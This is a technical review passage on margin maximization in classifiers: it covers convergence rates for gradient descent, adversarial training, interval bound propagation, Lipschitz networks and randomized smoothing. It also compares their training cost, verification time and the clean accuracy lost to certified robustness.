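*Implicitly Maximizing Margins with the Hinge Loss* (Lizama, 2020) introduces the **complete hinge loss**. Training with an ordinary hinge loss stops once every output margin reaches its target, but the complete hinge loss then raises the target by a fixed amount α. An example below the target contributes its full gradient however small the loss is. The gap to the maximum margin then shrinks like n/t for n examples, provided that the support vectors span the whole input space and α is larger than the step size times γ.

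The table shows four of the methods applied to the three-point example with a step size of 1. Each rescaling in PRGD counts as a step.

| Method | Proved gap to the maximum margin | Steps to 99% of the maximum | Steps to 99.9999% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1/log t | about 4 × 10¹⁵ | about 10^150,000 |
| Normalised gradient descent | 1/t | 97 | about 963,000 |
| Dual acceleration | (log t)/t² | 19 | about 1,960 |
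| PRGD | exponential in t | 19 | 63 |

The exponential rate therefore matters only to someone who needs many correct digits. Most of the benefit comes from dividing by the loss.

A support vector machine solver finds the maximum margin of a linear classifier directly, so these methods aren't needed there. Ji and colleagues report that even the batch perceptron, which follows the gradient of the smallest margin, beat the earlier gradient methods in their experiments on separable data. It matters more whether the faster methods also work for neural networks, and the evidence for that is indirect. Lizama trained a network on MNIST and got a test error of 1.39%, compared with 1.50% for normalised cross-entropy training and 1.80% for ordinary cross-entropy training. On CIFAR-10, normalised training did worst of the three. Lizama measured test error, not margins, so these results don't show that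 the margins grew faster.

### Adversarial training as a faster route

For a linear classifier, the loss in adversarial training contains a margin explicitly. The strongest ℓ2 attack of radius ε moves each example straight towards the boundary, which lowers its output margin by ε‖w‖. Let m_i be the distance of example i from the boundary, counted as negative on the wrong side. The exponential loss under attack is then the average of

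e^(−‖w‖(m_i − ε))

Larger weights lower this loss for an example only if its distance exceeds ε. Training therefore can't bring the loss close to zero until every example has a margin of at least ε.

Charles and colleagues proved that gradient descent on such a loss reaches a margin of ε in a number of steps polynomial in 1/(γ − ε). They give a short proof for the perceptron, an older algorithm that updates the weights only when it gets an example wrong. In the adversarial version, "wrong" means that the attacked example is misclassified. Each update then moves the weights by at least γ − ε in the best direction. But if the inputs have length at most 1, the weights have a length of at most √T(1 + ε) after T updates. Progress in one direction cannot exceed the total length, so

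T ≤ ((1 + ε)/(γ − ε))²

In the three-point example, a radius of 0.594 gives at most about 71,000 updates before the margin reaches 99% of the maximum.

The speed depends on both the gradient steps and the attacked examples. Charles and colleagues also considered a procedure that, in every round, picks any classifier that separates all the original and attacked examples so far. In the worst case, the number of rounds this takes grows exponentially with the dimension. In their experiments with gradient training on small data sets, the margin rose quickly to ε and then more slowly.

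Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, studied the slow later phase of training. On clean data, the loss near the best direction falls like e^(−γ‖w‖), where γ is the maximum margin, and the weights grow like (log t)/γ after t steps. Training against ℓ2 attacks of radius ε changes the exponent to −(γ − ε)‖w‖, so the weights grow like (log t)/(γ − ε). When ε is 90% of γ, they grow about ten times as fast. In the three-point example, this cuts the number of steps needed to reach 99% of the maximum margin from 4 × 10¹⁵ to about 9,000. But the rate is still logarithmic, and reaching 99.9999% would take about 10^15,000 steps.

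Li and colleagues obtained a faster rate by choosing the radius ε based on the planned number of training steps, T. They set ε so that γ − ε is 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the data. The weights then grow to a size of about √T, and the error, measured as one minus the cosine of the angle between the weights and the best direction, falls like 1/√T instead of 1/log T.

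This schedule is hard to use because whoever sets it must know the maximum margin precisely. With γ = 0.6, and ignoring the constants, the radius would be 0.59 for T = 10,000 steps and 0.599 for a million, so they must know the margin to within about 0.01 in the first case and 0.001 in the second. If the radius is too large, no classifier can withstand the attack on every example. Li and colleagues showed that training then settles on finite weights and is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on their size.

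*Faster Margin Maximization Rates for Generic and Adversarially Robust Optimization Methods*, by Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023), avoids this problem by dividing each step by the current adversarial loss. For ℓ2 attacks, the gap to the largest possible margin under attack shrinks like (log n)/T, or (log n)/T² with momentum. These rates are the same as on clean data, so the speed here comes from the normalised steps and not from the attack. The attack radius can stay fixed, but the proofs require it to be below γ/2 without momentum and below γ/3 with it. The results also cover some other norms, but not ℓ∞.

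### Fixed radii, ℓ∞ attacks and large steps

Adversarial training in practice usually combines an ℓ∞ attack, a fixed radius and a step size that doesn't depend on the loss. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, analysed this combination for linear classifiers with logistic loss. They proved that for any constant step size, however large, the weights converge to the direction with the largest ℓ2 margin under the attack. The distance to that direction shrinks at least as fast as (ln ln t)/(ln t), and a two-point example shows that convergence can be this slow.

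Both points, (½, ¼) and (½, ½), have label +1, and the attacker may change each coordinate by up to ¼. If both weights are positive, the attacker subtracts ¼ from every coordinate, which leaves (¼, 0) and (¼, ¼). The smallest output margin under attack is then w₁/4. Increasing w₂ makes the weight vector longer without changing this margin, so the best direction is (1, 0). But w₂ keeps growing, because increasing it lowers the loss on the second point and doesn't affect the loss on the first, whose second coordinate is now zero. Since w₂ grows like 4 ln ln t and w₁ grows like 4 ln t, the weight direction approaches (1, 0) at a rate of ln ln t / ln t.

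Between a thousand and a million steps, (ln ln t)/(ln t) falls from 0.28 to 0.19, and the rate 1/ln t halves from 0.14 to 0.07.

None of this contradicts the faster rates, because the conditions differ:

| Result | Attack | Radius | Step size | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | ℓ2 | Just below γ, depending on T | Constant, small | 1/√T, up to logarithms (1 − cosine) |
| Li and colleagues | Other norms | Fixed | Constant, very small | 1/log t (1 − cosine) |
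| Wang, Hu and colleagues | ℓ2 | Fixed, below γ/2 | Divided by the loss | (log n)/T (margin gap) |
| Feng and Paudice | ℓ∞ | Fixed | Any constant | (ln ln t)/(ln t) (distance between directions) |

The error measures also differ. One minus the cosine is about half the square of the angle, so the second row corresponds to an angle of order 1/√(log t). Feng and Paudice therefore improved on the earlier result for ℓ∞, and also removed its requirement that the step size be exponentially small in the dimension. The fast rates require either steps that grow as the loss falls or a radius set almost exactly to the maximum margin, and ordinary adversarial training has neither.

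Wu and colleagues showed in 2024 that a large constant step size, proportional to the number of steps T, can bring the clean logistic loss down to about 1/T², although the loss may go up and down at first. Feng and Paudice proved that no such guarantee exists under ℓ∞ attack. For every T above a modest minimum, there is a data set on which the adversarial loss after T steps stays above a fixed constant, whatever the step size. This data set consists of one example with a first coordinate of 2 and a huge number of tiny coordinates, all smaller than the attack radius. The weights on the tiny coordinates jump back and forth across zero, with larger jumps for larger steps, and the attacker gains a little from each weight.

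This is an extreme worst case, since the construction uses 16T⁴ tiny coordinates for T steps, or 1.6 × 10¹³ for a thousand steps. On any fixed data set, the adversarial loss still falls like 1/t, up to logarithmic factors.

### Two neurons and two data points

A network's boundary can also move when its units' thresholds shift, so slowly growing weights do not by themselves imply a slowly growing margin. Smorodinsky and colleagues settled this question for their two-neuron network, max(0, w₁x + b₁) − max(0, w₂x + b₂). Its best boundary is at 0, midway between the training points x = 1 and x = −1.

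Once the network classifies both points correctly, each neuron soon specialises. The first is active only at x = 1 and the second only at x = −1. With exponential loss, the updates are then

w₁ and b₁ each rise by (η/2) · e^(−(w₁ + b₁))

w₂ falls and b₂ rises by (η/2) · e^(−(b₂ − w₂))

The boundary lies where the two neurons cancel, at

x* = (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂)

Because w₁ and b₁ rise by equal amounts, w₁ − b₁ never changes, and neither does w₂ + b₂. The two output margins, w₁ + b₁ and b₂ − w₂, both grow like ln t and approach each other, so b₂ − b₁ tends to a constant, half the initial value of w₁ − b₁ + w₂ + b₂. The denominator grows like ln t, so the boundary approaches 0 like 1/ln t. Smorodinsky and colleagues proved that this rate holds for every constant step size up to 0.5 and almost every starting point with a loss below 0.5. The exceptions are starting points for which the constant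 is zero.

Suppose w₁ starts at 2, w₂ at −1 and both constants at 0, with a step size of 0.05. The boundary starts at 0, where the margin is largest. Training first shrinks the margin, because the second neuron has the smaller output margin and its weights change faster. The boundary moves to about 0.086 within 500 steps and then starts to return. It is at 0.083 after a thousand steps and 0.041 after a million, and it would need about 2 × 10²² steps to get within 0.01 of 0.

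Smorodinsky and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations from standard random starting weights, with the same step size and the constants b₁ and b₂ starting at zero. In 2,368 of them, the network learned to classify both points. Nearly all the others started with a weight of the wrong sign. Every successful run reached the balanced state the theory describes, most within a few hundred thousand steps. In about 10% of the successful runs, |b₂ − b₁| settled at 1 or more. For these runs to bring the boundary within 0.01 of its best position, the denominator would have to reach 100, which would take more than 10⁴⁰ steps.

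They call this prohibitively slow, and it is for reaching the optimum. But when the numerator is 1, the boundary is about 0.08 from its best position after a million steps, so the network already has about 92% of the largest possible margin. They also think larger networks are highly unlikely to converge faster, since the same slow dynamics could arise in part of them. That is plausible, but the theorem covers only this network.

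### Faster methods in networks

Smorodinsky and colleagues doubt that the accelerated methods for linear classifiers would carry over to neural networks, because very large steps can overshoot when the function is not linear. Such steps can also leave a ReLU permanently inactive. Suppose a unit has a weight of 0.1 on its only input, which is always positive, and an ordinary gradient step would lower that weight by 0.0005. If the loss is 0.001, dividing the step by the loss increases it to 0.5, and the weight becomes −0.4. The unit now outputs zero on every example, so its gradient is zero and training cannot reactivate it.

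The two-neuron network appears to be safe from this. The example that a neuron should ignore changes the neuron's weight and constant by equal amounts, and these changes cancel at the neuron's own example, so even a large step cannot switch the neuron off there. If each step is normalised by dividing it by the loss, the two output margins together grow by 2η per step. In the example above, the boundary would then be within 0.01 of its best position after about 940 steps instead of 2 × 10²². The logarithmic rate thus comes from gradient descent with a constant step size, not from the network. It is an open question whether normalised steps are as harmless in networks with many neurons and overlapping examples, but the faster growth of the normalised margin in Lyu and Li's MNIST experiments is encouraging.

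Adversarial training can also speed up how quickly a network fits its training data. Li and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer to tell the digits 2 and 9 apart. Adversarial training lowered the loss and raised the accuracy on the unaltered training images faster than ordinary training did. The advantage was largest for the narrowest network and shrank as the width increased. Li and colleagues suggest that wider networks have larger margins and would need a larger perturbation radius to benefit. The comparison counts training steps, but each adversarial step also included a 20-step attack.

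The usual limit on the step size may be looser in adversarial training. On a parabola with curvature λ, gradient descent with step size η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηλ at each step, so it diverges if λ exceeds 2/η. In ordinary full-batch training, the largest curvature of the loss (the sharpness) typically rises to about 2/η and then hovers there. Feng and Paudice trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and found that in adversarial training the sharpness rose at first, then gradually fell to well below 2/η. Random changes to the images did not have this effect, so the effect seems to depend on the attack. Feng and Paudice did not measure how quickly the margins grew.

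## What margin training costs in epochs and computing time

Measured training runs on image networks do not show the speed-ups predicted in theory for linear classifiers. Training for a provable margin usually takes more time per epoch (one pass through the training data) than ordinary training, and often more epochs as well. Its only possible speed advantage is reaching a given certified radius in fewer epochs than ordinary training, which may never reach that radius.

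### Why the radius has to grow gradually

IBP training works badly if it uses the full radius from the start. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, found two reasons for this. One is that the intervals explode in a network with random starting weights. If every unit in a layer has n inputs, the layer multiplies the average width of the intervals by

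(n/2) · (average size of a weight)

The width of each output interval is the sum of n input widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of a weight. The preceding ReLU halves the average width. With the usual starting weights, the ReLU and the layer together multiply the average width by √n/4. A 3 × 3 convolution with 64 input channels has n = 576, so it widens the intervals sixfold, and five such layers widen them 7,776 times. Training on such wide bounds can diverge or get stuck, for instance at a network that gives every picture the same scores.

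At ε = 0 the intervals have no width and the loss is the ordinary one. Raising ε slowly from there lets training tighten the bounds before they affect the loss much.

The other reason is that IBP training tends to switch units off. A ReLU whose input interval lies entirely below zero outputs exactly 0, the narrowest possible interval, but a unit that is off for every picture contributes nothing to the network's output. Shi and colleagues found that this problem got worse when ε rose faster.

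### From 3,200 epochs to 160

Shi and colleagues chose smaller starting weights, which make the widening factor exactly 1. They also added batch normalisation after every layer, which centres the intervals near zero and so keeps more units on. While ε was rising, they penalised wide intervals and any imbalance between always-on and always-off units.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The GPU-hours are their estimates, and the last three accuracies are averages over five runs.

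| Training | Epochs | Certified accuracy | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, Gowal and colleagues | 3,200 | 31.56% | 45 |
| CROWN-IBP, original version | 3,200 | 33.06% | 101 |
| CROWN-IBP, later and faster version | 2,000 | 33.38% | 58 |
| IBP without batch normalisation | 160 | 30.57% | not reported |
| IBP with batch normalisation in every layer | 160 | 32.99% | 2.4 |
| All three changes | 160 | 34.42% | 2.6 |

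The full method took 17 to 38 times fewer GPU-hours than the older runs and certified more images, but much of the saving did not depend on the new techniques. Plain IBP trained for 160 epochs scored only a point below Gowal and colleagues' 3,200-epoch result, although the networks differed somewhat. Batch normalisation then added 2.4 points, and the new starting weights and penalties together added 1.4. Without the penalties, the new starting weights slightly lowered certified accuracy.

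Too short a schedule lowers the share of images certified. With 70 epochs, the full method certified only 31.19%. Short schedules reduced this share more for CROWN-IBP than for IBP. CROWN-IBP certified 30.33% in 160 epochs, even with batch normalisation.

IBP training is slower than ordinary training. An epoch took 54.8 seconds with IBP at the full radius and 30.0 seconds with the ordinary loss, so 160 ordinary epochs would take about 1.3 hours. The certified network took 2.6 hours to train and still misclassified more than half of the unaltered test pictures.

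### Longer warm-up within a short schedule

Later work kept the short schedules but divided them differently. Kaulen and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 for 160 epochs at ε = 2/255 and for 260 at ε = 8/255. Their automated search could assign up to five epochs to warm-up, which uses the ordinary loss, while earlier work had used at most one. It could assign between ten epochs and three quarters of the schedule to ramp-up, during which ε increases. Shi and colleagues call both phases warm-up.

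The best settings for plain IBP often had longer warm-up and ramp-up phases than in earlier work, and gave more weight to the ordinary loss. MTL-IBP at 2/255 also benefited from more warm-up epochs. For SABR, a longer ramp-up helped on CIFAR-10, but a shorter one was better on TinyImageNet. The search varied many settings together, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the schedule.

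These runs also give a rough comparison of training times. With the same number of trials for each method at 2/255, the search took 96 hours for IBP, 227 for SABR, 237 for MTL-IBP and 318 for CROWN-IBP. SABR and MTL-IBP took longer than IBP largely because they run an attack at every step.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, gave the first proof that IBP training can succeed. They considered a two-layer ReLU network with two classes and logistic loss:

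f(x) = (1/√m) Σ a_r max(0, w_r · x)

Gradient flow trains only the first-layer weights w_r, while the m output weights a_r are random signs that stay fixed. The result assumes that no two training inputs can become parallel, even after an attacker changes both by up to ε. If ε is small enough and the network is wide enough, training reaches zero robust error with high probability. IBP then certifies every training example, so its certified accuracy on them equals the true robust accuracy. Convergence is linear, so the error shrinks by a constant factor per unit of training time.

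The condition on ε is extremely strict. For n examples in d dimensions, the largest allowed radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/(d^2.5 n³), which is about 10⁻²³ for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The limit also depends on the theorem's other factors and an unspecified constant, but realistic values would not bring it anywhere near 1/255.

If the radius is above the limit, the proof fails at every network width. Wang and colleagues see this as a possible limitation of IBP training, though training may still succeed without the guarantee. Comparable theorems for ordinary training also give a linear convergence rate, without limiting the radius. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect IBP training to fit the data in fewer steps.

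### Extra work in Lipschitz layers

Lipschitz networks need no gradually rising radius to keep interval bounds under control, but most of their layers add work to every training step. Brau and colleagues explain where that work arises:

| Method | Extra work during training | Extra work in the finished network |
|---|---|---|
| Parseval penalty | A few corrections after each update | None |
| AOL | Computing the rescaling from the weights | None, if the rescaled weights are stored |
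| Exponential convolution | Several convolutions in place of one | The same |
| Cayley and BRO convolutions | Fourier transforms and a matrix inverse for each frequency | Fourier transforms |
| Optimisation on orthogonal matrices | Matrix multiplications after each update | None |

AOL, exponential, Cayley and BRO layers compute their weights from a formula within the network, so training must evaluate the formula on every forward pass and differentiate through it on every backward pass. An exponential convolution applies its truncated series to each input, so it cannot store the result for reuse, and every extra term makes it slower. Brau and colleagues do not rank the layers, since the best choice depends on the available memory and computing time, the architecture and the target radius. They refer readers to a comparison by Prach and colleagues for measured speeds.

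*1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) observes that fitting the training data generally seems to be a bigger challenge for 1-Lipschitz networks than generalising to new data. A constraint that guarantees the margin can therefore slow the first stage of training, or stop the network from fitting the data at all.

### LipNeXt and low-precision arithmetic

LipNeXt shows that a large Lipschitz network need not take much longer per epoch than a small one. Hu and colleagues timed ImageNet training on a machine with eight H100 GPUs. They trained the largest network on two such machines and converted its time to the equivalent for one machine.

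| Network | Parameters | Minutes per epoch | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 5.3 | 32-bit |
| BRONet | 86 million | 10.5 | Complex numbers |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 8.9 | 16-bit |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 17.8 | 16-bit |

The smaller LipNeXt has about 20 times as many parameters as LiResNet but takes only 1.7 times as long per epoch, partly because it uses bfloat16. This format stores each number in 16 bits instead of 32, and modern GPUs multiply such numbers much faster. It covers about the same range of sizes as the 32-bit format but keeps only two or three significant digits.

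LipNeXt can be trained in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, because its shifts and orthogonal matrices keep values from growing from layer to layer. LiResNet estimates each block's Lipschitz constant by repeated multiplication and penalises the product of these estimates. In bfloat16 its numbers sometimes became too large to represent, so Hu and colleagues had to train it in 32-bit arithmetic. BRONet's Fourier transforms produce complex numbers, which common software does not support in bfloat16. A complex number with two 32-bit parts takes four times the memory of a bfloat16 number.

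Besides differing in precision, LipNeXt avoids Fourier transforms, and its optimiser adds at most five matrix multiplications per weight matrix at each update. Hu and colleagues did not time LipNeXt in 32-bit arithmetic, so the effect of each factor on training time is unknown. They report minutes per epoch, not total training time, which also depends on the number of epochs.

### Smoothed classifiers without an attack

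For smoothed classifiers, the measured saving comes from doing less work per step. Zhai and colleagues compared MACER, which rewards the certified radius directly, with SmoothAdv, which trains on attacks. The table gives their results at σ = 0.25:

| Data and training | Seconds per epoch | Epochs | Hours | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, noise only | 31 | 150 | 1.3 | 0.416 |
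| CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv | 1,990 | 150 | 82.9 | 0.538 |
| CIFAR-10, MACER | 504 | 150 | 21.0 | 0.531 |
| CIFAR-10, MACER | 504 | 440 | 61.6 | 0.556 |
| ImageNet, noise only | 2,155 | 90 | 53.9 | 0.470 |
| ImageNet, SmoothAdv | 7,724 | 90 | 193.1 | 0.528 |
| ImageNet, MACER | 3,537 | 120 | 117.9 | 0.544 |

MACER trained on 16 noisy copies of each picture, so each epoch on CIFAR-10 took 16 times as long as with noise-only training. SmoothAdv used eight copies but ran ten attack steps on each before the weight update, so it ran the network 88 times per picture. Over the same number of epochs, MACER took a quarter of the time SmoothAdv did and reached a slightly smaller radius. MACER needed more epochs to overtake SmoothAdv, and it did not keep that lead on the full test set.

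How much time MACER saves depends on the strength of the attack. At σ = 0.5, the SmoothAdv network used only two noisy copies, or 22 runs per picture by the same count. Zhai and colleagues list 82.9 hours for this network too, but that is probably the time for σ = 0.25. If so, MACER's advantage at σ = 0.5 was much smaller than it appears from their table.

### The time to verify a finished network

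Training time does not include the time needed to certify predictions, which differs enormously between methods. A Lipschitz network needs one run per picture. Certifying a smoothed classifier on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures would take about 42 hours at the 15 seconds per picture that Cohen and colleagues measured.

Complete verification can take longer than training. Kaulen and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on the best MTL-IBP networks from their search at 2/255, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Verifying ten networks took 1,311 hours, or about 131 hours each, while the search that trained and selected them took 237 hours in total.

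A small number of difficult pictures accounts for much of this time. The average was 47 seconds per picture, so at most about 5% of the pictures can have reached the time limit. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds cut the total from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR. Certified accuracy fell somewhat, but the networks with the best trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy stayed mostly the same. On TinyImageNet, the limit had to be 250 seconds for this to hold.

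Verification time also depends on the training method and the radius. Networks trained with plain IBP averaged 7 seconds per image at 2/255, because simple bounds settled most cases. MTL-IBP networks averaged 12 seconds at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues recommend a short time limit when comparing settings and a long one only for final results. They also argue that researchers should aim for networks that take little time to verify, rather than keep extending the limit to certify a few more images.

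### Comparing learning curves

MACER provides the most direct evidence on whether a margin term reduces the number of training steps. Zhai and colleagues also trained its networks without the margin term (λ = 0), keeping the 16 noisy copies. The table shows those results alongside their shorter and longer MACER runs on CIFAR-10. Each entry gives the average certified radius, followed by clean accuracy.

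| Noise level | No margin term, 440 epochs | Margin term, 150 epochs | Margin term, 440 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 0.488 / 82% | 0.531 / 76% | 0.556 / 81% |
| σ = 0.5 | 0.515 / 69% | 0.712 / 62% | 0.726 / 66% |

Training for 150 epochs with the margin term gave a larger average radius than 440 epochs without it, but not higher clean accuracy. This suggests that a margin term can reduce the training needed to reach a given certified radius, but not the training needed to fit the data well. However, the shorter runs also lowered the learning rate earlier. The comparison uses only final results, so the networks without the margin term may have reached their largest radius well before epoch 440.

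The faster fit that Li and colleagues saw on two digits came from adversarial training, which provides no certificate.

None of these studies tracked both training accuracy and certified accuracy throughout otherwise identical runs with and without a provable margin term. Lipschitz networks would suit such a comparison because certifying them after every epoch takes little computation. One group would train with ordinary cross-entropy and the other with the same loss plus a margin offset. Both groups would have the same architecture, starting weights and order of training images, and each loss would have its own learning rate, tuned with equal effort. Over several random seeds, the experimenters would record the steps and GPU-hours needed to reach, say, 90% training accuracy and 60% certified accuracy at 36/255. They would count runs that never reached a target as failures instead of leaving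 them out of the average. Repeating the experiment with IBP would test whether the result also holds for bound-based training, provided the count included the warm-up and ramp-up epochs.

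## How much accuracy a proved margin costs

Networks with provable margins misclassify more unaltered pictures than ordinary networks do. The drop in accuracy ranges from a third of a percentage point on handwritten digits to 37 points on small photographs. It depends on the norm, the radius, the amount of training data and the settings of the loss function.

### The cost in ℓ∞

Mao and colleagues trained the same convolutional architecture with the ordinary loss, with PGD attacks, and with several certified methods. The table includes MTL-IBP, which mixes attack and interval losses and did best overall on photographs.

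| Data and radius (ℓ∞) | Ordinary: clean | PGD: clean | MTL-IBP: clean | MTL-IBP: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.5% | 99.4% | 98.7% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.3% | 88.7% | 78.8% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.3% | 78.7% | 54.3% | 35.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 48.0% | 46.8% | 36.0% | 27.7% |

The PGD column helps to separate the accuracy lost to robustness from the accuracy lost to provability. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 2.6 points, and MTL-IBP lowers it by another 9.9. At 8/255 the two drops are 12.6 and 24.4 points. The PGD and MTL-IBP networks have almost the same accuracy under attack at 8/255, so the second drop is due to the proof requirement and brings no measurable gain in robustness.

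Adversarially trained networks also lose accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) finds that their clean accuracy is substantially lower than that of ordinary networks with the same or a similar architecture. But the robust CIFAR-10 networks it lists at 8/255 have clean accuracies of 82% to 94%, far above the 54% of MTL-IBP.

### The cost in ℓ2

Lipschitz networks lose less clean accuracy at the usual ℓ2 radii. Hu and colleagues report these CIFAR-10 results for LipNeXt and for an earlier network built from AOL layers:

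| Network | Generated pictures added | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL, 136 million parameters | No | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| LipNeXt, 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

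Among networks trained without generated pictures, AOL has the highest certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255. It leads the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt by 5.7 percentage points, although its accuracy on unaltered pictures is 13.4 points lower. At this radius, AOL certifies 68% of the pictures it classifies correctly, compared with 51% for LipNeXt.

A network can gain large certified radii by giving up accuracy. For example, suppose ten points lie on a line. Class A has three at 0 and two at 2, and class B has two at 1 and three at 3. A classifier with boundaries at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 classifies all ten correctly, but each has an input margin of only 0.5. A classifier with a single boundary at 1.5 gets the four middle points wrong, but the other six have input margins of 1.5. At a radius of 1, the second classifier has a certified accuracy of 60%, compared with 0% for the first.

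Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt network on ImageNet for each test radius. With two billion parameters and no generated images in training, LipNeXt reached 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. At a radius of 1, about seven times as large, clean accuracy was 41.0% and certified accuracy was 22.4%. The best previous Lipschitz network in their comparison reached 14.2% certified accuracy at that radius.

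Randomised smoothing still does considerably better on ImageNet at small radii. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier already certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, with 67% clean accuracy, although its certificates are only probabilistic.

### Why figures in different norms are not comparable

These tables don't show that LipNeXt, with 81.7% certified at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, is more robust than MTL-IBP, with 64.4% certified at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. An ℓ∞ attacker with a radius of 2/255 can move a CIFAR-10 picture by an ℓ2 distance of up to 111/255, about three times the radius certified for LipNeXt.

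An ℓ2 certificate at 111/255 covers every ℓ∞ change of up to 2/255. The largest LipNeXt certifies 55.8% of images at 108/255, so it probably certifies about 55% at 111/255, which is a rough lower limit on its ℓ∞ robustness at 2/255. That is about nine points less than MTL-IBP certifies, but LipNeXt's clean accuracy is 14 points higher. LipNeXt also has far more parameters and used generated images, so even the converted figures don't compare the training methods fairly.

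The conversion is much weaker in the other direction: an ℓ∞ certificate at 2/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 2/255.

### Comparing whole fronts

Every certified method has settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, so comparing one network per method can mislead. Kaulen and colleagues compared Pareto fronts instead. A network is on the Pareto front if no other network found is at least as good on both accuracies and better on one.

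The search tuned all the settings of each method together, including the learning rate, the training radius, the length of the ramp-up and the weights of the loss terms. After each trial, a statistical model predicted both accuracies for untried settings, along with the uncertainty of each prediction. The next trial used the settings with the largest expected gain in the area under the front.

For example, if we measure that area from a corner at 60% clean and 40% certified accuracy, a network with 80% clean and 60% certified accuracy covers 20 × 20 = 400 units. A second network with 70% and 64% adds 10 × 4 = 40. A third with 76% and 63% would add 6 × 3 = 18, because the first two already cover the rest of its rectangle.

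The search ran three times per method and benchmark, with 100 trials each. Complete verification of every network would have taken too long, so the search scored them with faster bounds. The complete verifier then checked only the networks on the resulting front, or one from each group of near-duplicates. Rankings from the fast bounds and from complete verification mostly agreed, with an average rank correlation of 0.76. For MTL-IBP at 2/255 the correlation was only 0.33, so the search may have missed some of the best settings for that method.

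The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy. The last column shows the network that Kaulen and colleagues chose from each front to compare with Mao and colleagues' result.

| Data, radius and method | Mao and colleagues | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, IBP | 67.49% / 55.99% | 69.18% / 55.99% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, CROWN-IBP | 67.60% / 57.11% | 76.33% / 60.94% |
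| CIFAR-10, 2/255, SABR | 77.86% / 63.61% | 80.15% / 64.44% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 79.87% / 64.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, IBP | 48.51% / 35.28% | 50.98% / 35.35% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, CROWN-IBP | 48.25% / 32.59% | 52.47% / 34.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, SABR | 52.71% / 35.34% | 56.06% / 34.26% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, MTL-IBP | 54.28% / 35.41% | 54.18% / 35.27% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255, SABR | 30.58% / 20.96% | 42.10% / 27.42% |
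| TinyImageNet, 1/255, MTL-IBP | 35.97% / 27.73% | 39.75% / 30.67% |

CROWN-IBP (2019) gained the most at 2/255. Kaulen and colleagues restored its gradual shift from the clean loss to the certified loss, which later users had dropped. They also avoided a faster approximation that Mao and colleagues had used, so tuning does not explain the whole gain.

At 8/255, the combined front includes networks from all four methods, and the certified accuracies in the table lie within about one point of each other. Plain IBP matches MTL-IBP in certified accuracy but has about three points less clean accuracy. Interval-based training has made little progress at this radius in eight years. Gowal and colleagues certified 32.04% with IBP in 2018, and Melis and colleagues reached 35.84% with distillation in 2026.

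On TinyImageNet, the tuned MTL-IBP network had a certified accuracy 2.5 percentage points higher than Melis and colleagues' distilled network, with almost the same clean accuracy. Carefully tuning an older loss can therefore matter more than using a new one.

All these figures are probably too high, because Kaulen and colleagues followed the common practice of choosing settings by their results on the test set. With the same settings, accuracies vary between random seeds with a standard deviation of up to 0.5 points. If 300 settings were equally good and varied by that much, the best result would be about 1.4 points above their average by chance.

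To measure the inflation, Kaulen and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 searches, choosing settings on a held-out fifth of the training images. At 2/255, every new front was worse than the corresponding old one throughout, and at 8/255 almost all the new results were worse. Training on fewer images may explain some of the drop.

### Whether accuracy and robustness conflict

One explanation for the lost accuracy is that no classifier can be both accurate and robust. In the example with ten points, this is true only for radii above 0.5, half the distance between the classes. At smaller radii, the classifier with three boundaries is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

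The radii used on CIFAR-10 are probably in the second range, because people rarely change their answers when a photograph changes by 8/255. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) makes this argument in more general terms. The PGD results are also evidence against an unavoidable conflict between clean accuracy and robustness, since adversarial training gave the same attacked accuracy at 8/255 with 24 points more clean accuracy. That comparison relies on the attacks having found most of the changes that would cause errors.

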